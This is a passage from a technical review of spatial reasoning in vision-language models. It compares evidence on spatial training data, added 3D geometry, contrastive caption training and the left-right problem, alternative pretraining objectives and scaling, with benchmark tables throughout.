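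Many of these datasets therefore add distances but not second views, which captions also lack. That matters for perspective-taking, which may need answers from more than one viewpoint. Models can also learn very different things from different sets of "spatial data". When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 590,000 samples from Cambrian-S, another spatial dataset, it scored 57.0 on VSI-Bench and 75.3 on the CV-Bench questions. With 500,000 of their own samples, it scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench and 91.8 on the CV-Bench questions. The choice of questions evidently matters a great deal at this size, and gains from adding more of the same mixture slowed as the dataset grew.

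Mallahnezhad and colleagues are more cautious than Chen and colleagues about the cause. They accept that adding spatial data improves models, but point out that this does not rule out an effect of the architecture or training objective. The reported improvements may also be overstated, since by their count only 10 of the 28 works used a main test that was independent of the work's own data pipeline.

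### Giving the model geometry directly

Other researchers would change the model's inputs or internal calculations so that it does not have to learn all its geometry from questions and answers. The simplest method is to supply a depth map with the picture, which works if the model has been trained to use one. In results that Mallahnezhad and colleagues cite, models trained with depth maps scored over 99% on a depth task, compared with roughly 84 to 90% for models given only the picture. But when researchers gave a depth map to GPT-4o without such training, its accuracy on object positions fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

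Spatial-MLLM and VLM-3R use features from networks that reconstruct a scene in 3D. One such network, VGGT, estimates 3D points and camera positions from ordinary images. Spatial-MLLM combines VGGT's internal features with those of the usual image encoder, while VLM-3R uses attention to add reconstruction and camera features to the visual tokens. The published scores cannot show whether geometry features work better than spatial training data alone, because the models were trained on different datasets. On VSI-Bench, VLM-3R scored 60.9, and Cambrian-S, which adds spatial training but no geometry features, scored 67.5.

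Two studies compared models with and without added geometry on equal data:

| Study and model | Added geometry | VSI-Bench without it | VSI-Bench with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | VGGT features | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Su and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 3D positions in attention | 68.80 | 73.28 |
| Su and colleagues, with extra training on turns | 3D positions in attention | 69.20 | 74.33 |

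Sun and colleagues found no benefit on VSI-Bench from the features of VGGT, an encoder built for 3D reconstruction. Features from DINOv3, a self-supervised image encoder, raised the score to 46.4, so an additional encoder could help.

Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DK-VLM*, offer a possible reason. A reconstruction network organises its features differently from a vision-language model, and the model has to learn to combine the two from a limited number of spatial examples. DK-VLM instead uses the estimated 3D positions to control how patches influence one another. For patches *i* and *j*, let **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ be their estimated points in the scene and *R*ᵢ the rotation of the camera that saw patch *i*. The displacement between them, in that camera's own directions, is

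*R*ᵢᵀ(**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ)

In five layers of the language model, a second attention calculation uses this displacement and the relative positions of the cameras. The original attention calculation still runs, and a learned weight mixes the two results. Two patches that are neighbours in the picture but metres apart in the room can then affect each other differently from two patches on the same object.

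DK-VLM also trains a small prediction head to predict the distance and direction between pairs of patches from the output of the second attention calculation. This objective trains the model to match the estimated geometry, and removing it lowered the VSI-Bench score from 74.33 to 73.20. When Su and colleagues kept the added parameters but removed the geometric transformations, the score fell to 70.02, close to the plain model's 69.20. Most of the gain therefore came from the 3D positions, and little from the added parameters.

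This is the best evidence against the claim that the ordinary architecture is sufficient, at least with the amount of spatial data this team had. Spatial training still made the bigger difference, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's score by about 11 points, from 57.9 to 68.8, while the added geometry contributed another 4.5. The reconstruction network also learned its geometry from its own training data, so the method doesn't show that captioned images were enough.

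The advantage may be limited to scenes with several views. On CV-Bench, which uses single photographs, DK-VLM scored 84.5, slightly below the 85.1 that Qwen3-VL-8B scored without this training. A moving camera shows the same objects from different positions, which gives a reconstruction network much more information about their layout than a single photograph.

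## Would captions full of spatial relations be enough?

If dual encoders struggle with spatial relations because their training captions leave them out, captions that always state a true relation should teach a model to tell left from right. If the contrastive objective is the problem, such captions should make little difference unless the same batch also contains the same objects in the opposite arrangement. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried both spatial captions and batches with opposite arrangements, and neither was enough. Two other teams have nevertheless taught contrastive models something about left and right.

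### Raising the share of captions that state a relation

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on the same 373,528 images and varied only the captions. In seven conditions, the share of captions that stated a true relation ranged from 0 to 100%. In the eighth, every caption stated a relation, but the researchers chose the relation word at random, so about half the captions were false. They trained three models per condition, and each model saw 29 million examples, or about 78 passes through the images.

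In the What'sUp test of left and right, the models had to pick which of two photographs of the same objects matched a caption, such as "a mug to the left of a chair". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Captions that state a relation | Left-right accuracy | Cosine similarity of "left" and "right" captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.3% | 0.998 |
| 1% | 49.4% | 0.794 |
| 5% | 50.8% | 0.973 |
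| 10% | 51.0% | 0.956 |
| 25% | 50.2% | 0.983 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 0.984 |
| 100% | 49.7% | 0.987 |
| 100%, relation chosen at random | 51.0% | 0.948 |

Accuracy averaged 50.0% over all 24 models, with no trend. Even the 1% condition has about five times the share of spatial captions that Kamath and colleagues found in LAION-2B in 2023, so if scarcity were the main problem, accuracy should have risen somewhere in this range. The models trained on random relations did no worse than those trained on true ones, which suggests that the models learned to match captions to images without using the relation words.

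Part of the problem is that the text encoder gave "left" and "right" captions almost the same vector, as measured by cosine similarity, even when every caption stated a relation. The one clear exception, at 1%, did not improve accuracy. More varied wording raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points, even with 2,100 constructions, including some that replaced "left of" with "west of" or listed the objects in order from left to right.

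Relational captions may have had a small effect on the image encoder. A linear probe on the pooled embedding distinguished left from right with 74.7% accuracy in models trained only on relational captions, compared with 66 to 73% in models trained without them. With only three models per condition, this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, the captions made the information slightly easier to recover from the image vector with a probe, but it still could not be recovered by matching the vector with a caption.

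### Putting the opposite relation in the same batch

A further experiment supplied the incentive that ordinary batches lack. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made a mirrored copy of each image and swapped "left" and "right" in the copy's caption. In one set of runs, each original and its copy were always in the same batch of 1,024, and in the other they were always in different batches. Both sets used the same 65,536 examples, so only the grouping differed.

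Before training, the researchers decided that accuracy of 70% or more would support the idea and 55% or less would count against it. The three models with both versions in the batch scored 47.1, 48.5 and 52.9%. The other three scored 39.8, 41.7 and 48.5%. The first three did better on average, but only because the other three fell below chance.

This is evidence against the simple version of the objective view, in which a model learns a relation as soon as the batch requires it. It is weaker evidence about what a well-trained model would do, because each model saw its 65,536 examples more than 400 times and may have learned to recognise individual pictures. The patch features were also poor: on the composites with four possible directions, the readout from them scored 32 to 37%, compared with 81 to 99% for the public encoders. The researchers reply that a probe on the models' pooled embeddings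 still reached 71 to 74% on What'sUp, so the models had encoded enough information about position to match it with a caption.

Starting from a pretrained model avoids the problem of poor features. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fine-tuned a public CLIP model in three ways, each time on 256,000 image-caption pairs. The original model scored 50.5% on left and right. It scored 51.5% after they trained a small set of added weights, 49.5% after training with hard negatives like NegCLIP's, and 48.5% after training on simulated scenes with their left-right swaps in the same batch. In the last case, the training loss fell to 0.013, so the model matched the simulated pictures to their captions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to photographs. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues had also fine-tuned on captions with switched prepositions, without large improvement.

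### Mirrored images and their captions

Mirroring is a common way to get more training images, but it makes a caption false if the caption mentions left or right. *SIGMA* (2026), which trains a model to locate edited regions of images, found such words in 5.7% of its editing instructions. Since training mirrored half the images, about 2.9% of the examples could have an instruction that named the wrong side. *SIGMA* avoided this by not mirroring images whose instructions contained those words.

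*Augment the Pairs* (Yi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2023) compared this remedy with mirroring the image and swapping "left" and "right" in the caption, using a model that draws a box around each object a phrase refers to. Mirroring with swapped words worked better, especially for phrases that pick out one object among several. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used much the same augmentation without success, and the training objective may explain the difference. A box-drawing model has to output a position, so confusing "the left cup" with "the right cup" produces a measurable error. A dual encoder only has to give the correct image-caption pair a higher score.

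### Small encoders that learn left from right

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) shows that a contrastive loss can teach the left-right relation when the images and captions are very simple. Each image is a row of ten pixels. An object is a single pixel whose value is a number for its kind, and background pixels are zero. If object 17 is to the left of object 19, the caption is "17 is on the left of 19", with "is on the left of" treated as one word.

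The researchers left five kinds of object out of the two-object training images, so the models saw them only alone. They then tested the models on pairs of these objects. With ten kinds of object in total, a one-layer model hardly generalised. With 20 kinds, it chose the correct caption 82% of the time, and with 25 kinds, 89%. A model that recognised the objects but not their order would get 50%. Adding more kinds of object helped much more than showing each pair in more layouts, which made little difference.

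The model learns the order through attention. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the pixels and becomes the pooled embedding. How strongly it attends to a pixel depends mainly on a score with two parts, one for the object's identity and one for its position:

*s* = *q*·*e* + *q*·*p*

Here *q* is a vector computed from the class token, and *e* and *p* represent the pixel's content and position after the model's learned transformations. For one attention head, the right object's score minus the left object's is *T* + *Π*, where *T* is the difference due to identity and *Π* is the difference due to position. If the two objects swap places, *T* changes sign and *Π* does not, so the difference becomes −*T* + *Π*. The head scores the same side higher in both images only if |*Π*| > |*T*|.

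For example, if *T* is 1 and *Π* is 3, the differences are 4 and 2, and the head attends more to the right-hand object both times. If *Π* is only 0.5, the differences are 1.5 and −0.5, so the head attends more to the same object whichever side it is on. In the models that generalised, the position part rose or fell steadily across the row, which made some heads attend more to the right and others more to the left. The pooled embedding therefore received different information about the object on each side.

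To check whether this gradient was responsible, Yamamoto and colleagues removed the main position term from the attention scores of the model trained on 20 kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 82% to 55%, and removing all the position terms lowered it to 50%. The model could still tell which two objects were present. A model trained on only ten kinds of object didn't have the gradient, perhaps because a model can learn a few pairs one by one but needs a general rule for many.

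The result also holds in slightly richer settings. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 98% for images of 4 by 4 pixels. With three objects, a two-layer model ranked all three correct captions at the top 82% of the time, but 28% without the main position term. A small model trained to predict the next word reached 94% and developed a similar gradient.

It is not known whether large models work this way on photographs. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Cui and colleagues mirrored the position codes in two Qwen2.5-VL models, and more than 90% of the up-down answers stayed the same. The experiment shows that these models use the horizontal codes to tell left from right, but not that they use the same gradient.

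### A small gain on real photographs

Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, trained a full-sized CLIP model with opposite relations in the same batch and measured a gain on photographs. They used an image generator to make ten pictures for each of 867 nouns, then pasted pairs of objects onto generated backgrounds. Each pair produced two images that were identical except that the objects swapped sides. Every batch of 512 contained 32 such image pairs, and the rest was ordinary COCO data.

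The test was the left-right part of ARO's relation questions, where the wrong caption swaps the two objects. Accuracy rose from 49% to 57% on "left of" and from 49% to 56% on "right of". On about 15,500 questions, these gains are well outside sampling error, but they are small. Answering 13% of the questions correctly and choosing at random on the rest would give about the same score. Some captions are ambiguous even to people, which limits how high any model can score.

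The vectors for "left" and "right" captions also moved apart, with their average cosine similarity falling from 0.989 to 0.595. Part of this drop occurred because the text vectors spread out in general, as shown by the similarity between two random nouns falling from 0.79 to 0.17. But the gap between "left" and "right", measured as one minus the cosine, grew from about 5% to about 49% of the gap between two nouns. The text encoder had therefore learned to clearly distinguish the two relations, unlike the from-scratch models trained entirely on relational captions.

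Hoehing and colleagues took their nouns from the test questions, so the experiment does not show whether the model can apply the relation to new kinds of object. They also did not run a control that put the two versions of each image in different batches, so the gain could come from the shared batches, as they believe, or from training on many clear examples of left and right.

### Why the results differ

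The toy models had less to learn from their examples than Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's models did, and they did not succeed by seeing more of them. With 20 kinds of object, Yamamoto and colleagues had about 2,200 training images and showed each one 10,000 times, or 22 million examples in total. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's models saw 29 million. In the toy images, an object is always one identical pixel on an empty background. In a photograph, the model has to recognise a dog at any size or angle, among other things that also attract attention. Differences in how much attention objects attract correspond to *T*, so a position gradient would probably have to be much steeper to outweigh them.

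Opposite arrangements are also common in the toy world. By the same figures, about one image in five in a random batch of 50 has a counterpart showing the same two objects reversed. With 25 kinds of object, the share is closer to one in nine, yet the one-layer model generalised better. Frequent opposites may still be necessary, but within this range the variety of objects mattered more.

The language is also simpler, because the word "right" never appears in the main toy experiment and the text encoder only has to record which object comes first. When Yamamoto and colleagues added "is on the right of", the one-layer text encoder failed completely on unseen pairs, and they needed a second layer to reach 92%. What'sUp tests the harder skill, because its captions keep the objects in the same order and change the relation word, while ARO swaps the objects and keeps the word. A model could therefore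 improve on ARO by learning word order and still be unable to tell "left" from "right" on What'sUp. Neither team reports results for its fine-tuned models on the other's test.

The direction of the comparison also matters. Hoehing and colleagues had the model choose between two captions for one image, whereas Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had it choose between two photographs for one caption. When choosing between captions, a model that prefers one wording, such as "left", can get almost every "left" item correct and almost every "right" item wrong. Comparing photographs for a fixed caption removes the effect of that preference. However, a preference for either word can't explain Hoehing and colleagues' gain, because both captions in each of their questions contain the same relation word.

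The training recipes also differed. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fine-tuned all of the model's weights, they used a learning rate one hundredth of Hoehing and colleagues' and trained for 2,000 steps, the length of the other team's warm-up. Their What'sUp test has only 206 left-right photographs, so each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and a single run could easily fail to show a gain of seven points. The results from the 24 models trained from scratch are much harder to dismiss, because they consistently stayed near 50%.

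Pooling may limit how much any of these methods can help. It can preserve order, as the toy encoder learned to do when combining its pixels into one vector, but public encoders lose order on crowded photographs, and changing the text vectors cannot restore it. Text-generating models avoid pooling and can gain more from similar training. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on questions with closely matched wrong answers raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 62.8% to 85.9% on CV-Bench's relation questions, although LLaVA-1.5-7B gained only three points. Adding a contrastive term to the loss brought no further improvement.

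### The untested case: web scale

Nobody in this debate has trained a dual encoder on web-scale data with mostly relational captions. The OpenCLIP models in Kamath and colleagues' comparison were trained on at least 3 billion examples, roughly a hundred times as many as each of the 24 models here. Relational captions might start to help once an encoder recognises objects well, or the models might stay at 50%, as the public ones have. The small runs cannot rule out either outcome.

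A useful version of the experiment would vary the share of relational captions separately from the share of images whose opposite is in the same batch. It would also need many kinds of object, since Yamamoto and colleagues found variety important, and tests with both swapped objects and swapped relation words. The captions would be a serious obstacle, because automatic captioning is the only practical way to write hundreds of millions of them, and in the SPRIGHT dataset it got about a third of the checked sentences wrong. Opposites are easier to produce, at least for left and right, because a program can mirror an image and swap "left" and "right" in its caption.

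## Does a different pretraining objective help?

Adding relations to the captions, or opposite arrangements to the batch, does not change the contrastive objective. A more direct test is to pretrain the encoder with another objective and keep everything else fixed. This is hard because most public encoders also differ in their training images, captions, size and resolution. The closest experiments suggest that other objectives make depth much easier to recover from an encoder's features but do little to help distinguish left from right.

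### Four encoders in the same LLaVA

In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same language model and data but four different encoders. CLIP and Google's SigLIP are both contrastive, but SigLIP's loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. SigLIP 2 adds captioning and self-supervised losses. Apple's AIMv2 is generative. During pretraining, a decoder attached to the encoder predicts the image's patches and then the words of its caption.

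They also trained a second version of each model with two-dimensional position codes. Each cell gives the percentage score without these codes, then with them.

| Encoder | CV-Bench, 2D | VSR | TopViewRS | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 38.4 → 28.3 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 34.9 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
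| AIMv2 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that encoders trained with denser or generative objectives can improve spatial performance, and they say AIMv2 scored best on CV-Bench among their variants. But in their own results, the CLIP version scored 49.0% and the AIMv2 version 46.6%, a gap that could be chance on about 1,400 questions. They also name SigLIP 2 as the best variant on TopViewRS, a test of reading maps from above, but CLIP scored highest in their results.

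AIMv2 clearly leads only in counting. It scores lower on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which tests both counting and relative position, so that result gives no sign that its advantage extends to position. With position codes, AIMv2 also has the best VSR score, 60.3%, but guessing gives 50% and each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

The SigLIP 2 results also fit the conclusion poorly. SigLIP 2 has denser losses than CLIP, but without the position codes it scored lower on all three spatial tests in the table.

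The study used images of 256 by 256 pixels, and this low resolution may have limited every variant's performance. Alam and colleagues name resolution as a factor they have yet to test. Qi and colleagues measured 56.6% on the same part of CV-Bench for the standard LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes 336-pixel images.

### Position codes with rows and columns

LLaVA's language model uses rotary position codes. Before comparing two tokens, it rotates their vectors by angles proportional to their positions in the sequence, so the comparison depends on how many positions apart they are. When image tokens are arranged row by row, vertical neighbours therefore count as far apart. The two-dimensional version rotates separately for row and column, so an offset such as "one down, two across" produces the same relative rotations anywhere in the image.

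These codes raised VSR scores for all four encoders, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. They lowered TopViewRS and CountBenchQA scores for all four, and CV-Bench scores for three. The new codes may conflict with the original ones, which the language model learned from text, a possibility Alam and colleagues plan to investigate.

Improving the language model's position codes may also have had little benefit. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that newer models get left and right mainly from the encoder's position codes, and hardly at all from the language model's. If LLaVA does the same, better codes in the language model would mostly duplicate information already in the patch features.

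### Losses that apply to every patch

The best separation of objective from captions comes from TIPS, a Google encoder designed for spatial detail. Maninis, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TIPS*, kept the contrastive loss and added two others. Both use a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the whole image:

- **Self-distillation**: the encoder sees small crops of the image, and its pooled vector for each crop has to match the teacher's vector for the whole.
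- **Masked prediction**: the encoder sees the image with some patches hidden, and has to predict the teacher's vector for each hidden patch.

TIPS also trains on both web captions and captions generated by a captioning model, with a separate pooled embedding for each kind. A web caption for a photograph of a car might give the car's model and price, while the generated caption describes a black SUV "in front of a building".

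To measure what the encoder had learned about depth, they froze it and trained a linear classifier to predict distances in NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. The error is in metres, and lower is better. All the encoders compared were the same size.

| Captions | Losses | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Contrastive | 0.620 |
| Synthetic | Contrastive | 0.544 |
| Both | Contrastive | 0.588 |
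| Web | Contrastive, self-distillation | 0.589 |
| Web | Contrastive, self-distillation, masked prediction | 0.511 |
| Both | Contrastive, self-distillation, masked prediction | 0.478 |

The two changes hardly interact. Using both kinds of caption lowers the error by 0.032 without the extra losses and by 0.033 with them. The extra losses lower it by about 0.11 whichever captions the encoder has, so in this setting changing the objective helps more than three times as much as using both kinds of caption. Replacing the web captions entirely with synthetic ones lowers the error by 0.076, more than using both does, but accuracy at recognising objects then falls from 76.9% to 70.0%. The extra losses also require more computation per image, because the encoder has to process the crops, and part of their benefit may come from this added computation.

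Masked prediction accounts for most of the gain from the training losses. This makes sense because predicting a hidden patch requires the encoder to infer what belongs at that position, such as the line where a wall meets the floor.

In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended masked prediction so that the encoder also has to match the teacher's vectors for the visible patches. They added the original and extended versions separately to an otherwise ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data. Depth error fell from 0.571 with CLIP alone to 0.458 with the original version and 0.434 with the extended one. The extension did more to improve the match between patches and words. On a test of labelling image regions by name, CLIP alone scored 4.3, the original version 8.0 and the extended version 22.9.

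They also found that training on long, detailed captions alone worked less well than alternating them with short ones. They attribute this to the amount of detail, which makes the right caption too easy to pick out from the batch. This is a problem for the plan to fix contrastive training with richer captions, because each added detail gives the model another way to find the match without using the spatial relation.

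### Better depth, but no better at left and right

None of these changes enabled TIPSv2 to match a caption to the correct side. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested two versions of the model on left and right in What'sUp. The versions scored 48.1% and 47.6%, where chance is 50%. The new losses act on image features and do nothing to separate the vectors for "left" and "right" captions or to align them with the difference between the images.

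The training recipe may make this worse. Both TIPS and TIPSv2 randomly mirror training images, which can make a caption that says "left" false.

SigLIP 2 was also at chance in image-caption matching, but its patch features may be better than CLIP's. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied their untrained readout to What'sUp photographs, it distinguished left from right with 86 to 99% accuracy for three SigLIP 2 encoders and 69 to 81% for five CLIP-style vision transformers. The smallest SigLIP 2 model scored 86%, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the encoders also differ in training data and pooling.

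SpatialCLIP (2025) gives CLIP a vision transformer that places image patches in three dimensions, trains the model on rewritten captions, and adds hard negatives with altered spatial phrases. The paper reports large gains in spatial understanding, but because it combines these changes, we can't tell from the overall result how much the objective contributed.

### Encoders trained without text

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images alone, with losses much like the two that TIPS adds, and do well on tests of three-dimensional structure. Maninis et al. and Cao et al. tested frozen encoders on depth and surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face).

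| Encoder | Pretraining | Depth error (m) | Surface-normal error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Contrastive | 0.580 | 25.6 |
| CLIP, large | Contrastive | 0.553 | 24.3 |
| OpenCLIP, giant | Contrastive | 0.541 | – |
| SigLIP 2 | Contrastive, captioning, self-supervised | 0.466 | 23.0 |
| DINOv2, giant | Self-supervised | 0.372 | 20.7 |
| DINOv3, large | Self-supervised | 0.352 | – |
| TIPSv2, giant | Contrastive, self-supervised | 0.334 | 21.7 |

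Size does not explain the ranking. The OpenCLIP model is larger than the DINOv2 model but has a much higher depth error. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are the same size, yet their depth errors differ by 0.114 metres. Training data could explain some of the ranking, because DINOv2 and TIPS were trained on web images chosen to resemble established vision datasets, including some used for testing. But the TIPS experiments, which varied the losses separately, show that much of the advantage comes from the objective.

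The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) attributes the weakness of contrastive encoders to the lack of geometry in their training captions. According to this explanation, the weakness comes from the objective and the data together, and a self-supervised objective avoids it because it doesn't use captions.

The advantage disappears for directions in the image plane. In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes on frozen DINOv2 and SigLIP features identified spatial directions with about 85% accuracy, matching the best result for CLIP. This is unsurprising because the position codes already supply location, whereas an encoder has to learn depth from training.

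Even the self-supervised encoders may have more geometry to learn. *SpatialBoost* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the three-dimensional layout of ordinary photographs, describes it in words, and uses a language model to train existing encoders on the descriptions. The paper reports gains for DINOv3 and other encoders, but the method adds new data as well as a new objective, so the gains may not come from the objective alone.

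### What survives inside a vision-language model

Better features do not always produce a better vision-language model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 encoders with each of three small language models and trained all 210 combinations with the same recipe. Small DINOv2 encoders ranked near the bottom.

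This is weak evidence about spatial understanding, because the 11 benchmarks cover general question answering, captioning and reading text, among other things. *RADIO1D* (2026) reports that DINOv3 has much more spatially coherent patch features than SigLIP 2 but is weaker at reading text. Yang and colleagues also kept the encoders frozen, which disadvantages DINOv2 because nothing in its pretraining connects its features to words.

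Results on localisation, where a model has to indicate where a described object is, are more favourable. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) includes these comparisons:

| Encoder | Image size (pixels) | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 224 | 44.9 |
| SigLIP, base | 384 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP, SO400M | 224 | 44.3 |
| SigLIP, SO400M, with DINOv2 | 224 | 53.6 |

SO400M has more than four times as many parameters as the base model, but was no better at the same resolution. Adding DINOv2 helped about as much as raising the resolution. But the combined encoder is larger still, and such combinations needed a stronger connector to train reliably, so the self-supervised objective may explain only part of the gain. Raising the resolution alone added nine points, so comparisons of encoders that run at different image sizes can also be misleading.

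Other evidence suggests that the pretraining objective matters little if the encoder keeps learning alongside the language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same encoder with four objectives (contrastive, self-supervised and two types of captioning), using equal data and computation. They then trained each encoder further as part of a vision-language model. When total training computation was equal and encoder pretraining took up to 15% of it, all four did about as well as an encoder that started from random weights. Using 60% for pretraining made the results worse. Even when the researchers did not count the computation used for pretraining, more pretraining improved object recognition but not question answering.

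This is the best-controlled comparison of objectives, but it is not mainly spatial. The score averages 16 benchmarks in four categories, and CV-Bench belongs to just one of them, so a moderate spatial difference could easily disappear in the average. The data also favoured joint training in one respect, because the encoders were pretrained on text that websites attach to images, while the full models learned from detailed captions written by a Qwen model. The results are compatible with the depth experiments, because a frozen encoder has to supply all the geometry the classifier needs, whereas an encoder that continues to train can learn more of it later.

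### Training the whole model to predict images

A vision-language model can also learn to generate images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with two losses, one for predicting the next word and one for removing noise from an image's feature vectors, a form of diffusion. They compared several kinds of visual features and found that SigLIP 2's worked best for both answering questions and generating pictures. Raw pixels were fairly close behind on questions. Every model in this comparison used both losses, so the comparison doesn't show how much learning to generate images helped with understanding them.

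Their question-answering score covers the same 16 general benchmarks that Brown and colleagues used. The most spatial test is navigation, where the model sees a view, reads a description of a movement and generates the next view. Tong and colleagues found that this ability came mainly from general training data such as video, rather than from recordings of navigation. The model has to learn how a scene shifts as the camera moves, which is relevant to perspective-taking, but the test doesn't show whether the model could use that knowledge to answer a question.

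*Spa3R* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pretrains an encoder to predict the geometric and semantic features that would be visible from a new viewpoint. The encoder compresses several views of a scene without being given the camera positions, and an adapter then passes its output to a vision-language model. This objective rewards learning geometry more directly than predicting hidden patches in a single photograph does.

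Some spatial tests measure image generation rather than understanding. *Multimodal Flow* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single noise-removal objective for both words and images. Its model scored 81% for relative position on GenEval, an image-generation test, compared with 53% for the best of the other unified models listed in the paper. The paper's main tests of understanding are VQAv2, MMBench and POPE, none of which is primarily about layout.

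In *UMM-JEPA*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue that generation helps understanding only when the model predicts the kind of features it uses to understand images. Their model takes a caption and predicts SigLIP 2's features for the picture, first as 4 vectors and then as 16, 64 and 256. During training, it also receives parts of the coarser versions. It averaged 51.71 over 16 visual benchmarks, compared with 46.36 for a baseline trained only to understand images.

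UMM-JEPA trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of images and captions, but this data does not explain its overall gain. When the researchers gave the same material to the baseline as ordinary captioning data, the baseline's group averages changed by no more than 0.26 points. Most of the improvement was in reading charts and documents and in locating described objects. Only two of the 16 benchmarks, VSR and ViewSpatial, are mainly about spatial relations. The table gives scores before and after all the models received the same fine-tuning on questions.

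| Model | What it learns to generate | VSR | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Text only | 49.0 → 48.5 | 31.5 → 33.1 |
| UMM-VQ | Discrete image codes | 52.8 → 48.5 | 32.6 → 33.1 |
| Show-o2 | Compressed images, by removing noise | 52.7 → 48.5 | 33.1 → 34.4 |
| UMM-JEPA | SigLIP 2 features | 55.6 → 51.4 | 34.2 → 35.1 |

The VSR results are weak evidence of spatial understanding, because even the best score is only a few points above chance. After fine-tuning, three of the models scored exactly 48.53%, which suggests they gave the same answer to every statement. UMM-JEPA's 51.4% is within sampling error of chance.

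The gain on ViewSpatial is small and may not come from the main objective. UMM-JEPA scored 32.0% without its additional loss for reconstructing images from text. The baseline scored 32.5% with only its attention changed to let patches exchange information in both directions.

The evidence is better that the new objective helps a model represent where objects are. A linear probe on the frozen model's visual tokens correctly classified whether two patches belonged to the same object 68.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the baseline with equal data. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate a described object, UMM-JEPA led the original baseline by 13.9 points before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the lead shrank to 2.4 points, so fine-tuning had given the baseline most of the new objective's benefit on that test.

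## Does more spatial training data build a general ability?

Developers can train a model on more spatial questions without changing its design or objective. With enough of this training, the model should also improve on questions unlike those it practised if it is learning a general ability, but mainly on tests that resemble its training data if it is learning separate skills.

### Eight million examples

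*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest open experiment on this question. The team fine-tuned existing models, without changing their architectures, on SenseNova-SI-8M, a collection of about 8.5 million question-answer pairs. About 3.3 million pairs come from public spatial datasets, and 0.6 million are general questions about images. The team generated the other 4.5 million from annotated 3D scenes, emphasizing perspective-taking, which public datasets rarely cover.

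The table gives scores before and after training. MMSI-Bench consists of questions that experts wrote by hand, each about several images, and SITE combines more than thirty existing datasets.

| Test | Chance | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 34.0 | 33.0 → 63.7 | 42.1 → 68.8 | 57.9 → 64.8 |
| MindCube-Tiny | 33.0 | 37.5 → 41.8 | 41.5 → 85.7 | 29.4 → 73.8 |
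| ViewSpatial | 26.3 | 32.6 → 52.7 | 38.7 → 54.7 | 42.2 → 51.2 |
| MMSI-Bench | 25.0 | 26.5 → 34.2 | 28.0 → 43.3 | 31.1 → 38.1 |
| SITE | 0.0 | 30.0 → 36.8 | 41.1 → 47.7 | 45.8 → 49.6 |
| BLINK | 38.1 | 50.8 → 52.4 | 53.5 → 63.9 | 66.7 → 61.9 |
| 3DSRBench | 45.8 | 47.7 → 50.5 | 44.3 → 55.5 | 53.9 → 53.2 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 25.0 | 60.1 → 62.8 | 76.3 → 72.0 | 77.7 → 72.5 |

InternVL3-8B gained most on two tests that closely resemble data in the training mix. The mix includes MindCube's own training questions, which don't overlap with the test, and VSI-590K, a public set of spatial questions about videos. It has no dedicated training set for EmbSpatial-Bench, where both 8-billion-parameter models got worse. Bagel, a model that also generates images, fell from 73.1 to 69.0 on the same test.

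InternVL3-8B also gained about 10 points on BLINK and 11 on 3DSRBench. These gains look like transfer to unfamiliar questions, but most of the 3DSRBench gain may come from a low baseline. The model's starting score on that test was below chance, and Liu and colleagues measured 52.7 for the same model without the spatial training. The stronger Qwen3-VL-8B got worse on both tests, and the two models finished within about two points of each other. The data seems to have moved both models towards the same level.

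The smaller InternVL3 model kept pace with the larger one on measurement and spatial relations but fell behind on perspective-taking. On MindCube, it gained 4 points, while the larger model gained 44. Cai and colleagues suspect that 2 billion parameters are too few to learn how a scene changes with the viewpoint. This can't be the whole explanation, because on ViewSpatial, another test of perspective-taking, the smaller model gained more than the larger one and scored only two points lower.

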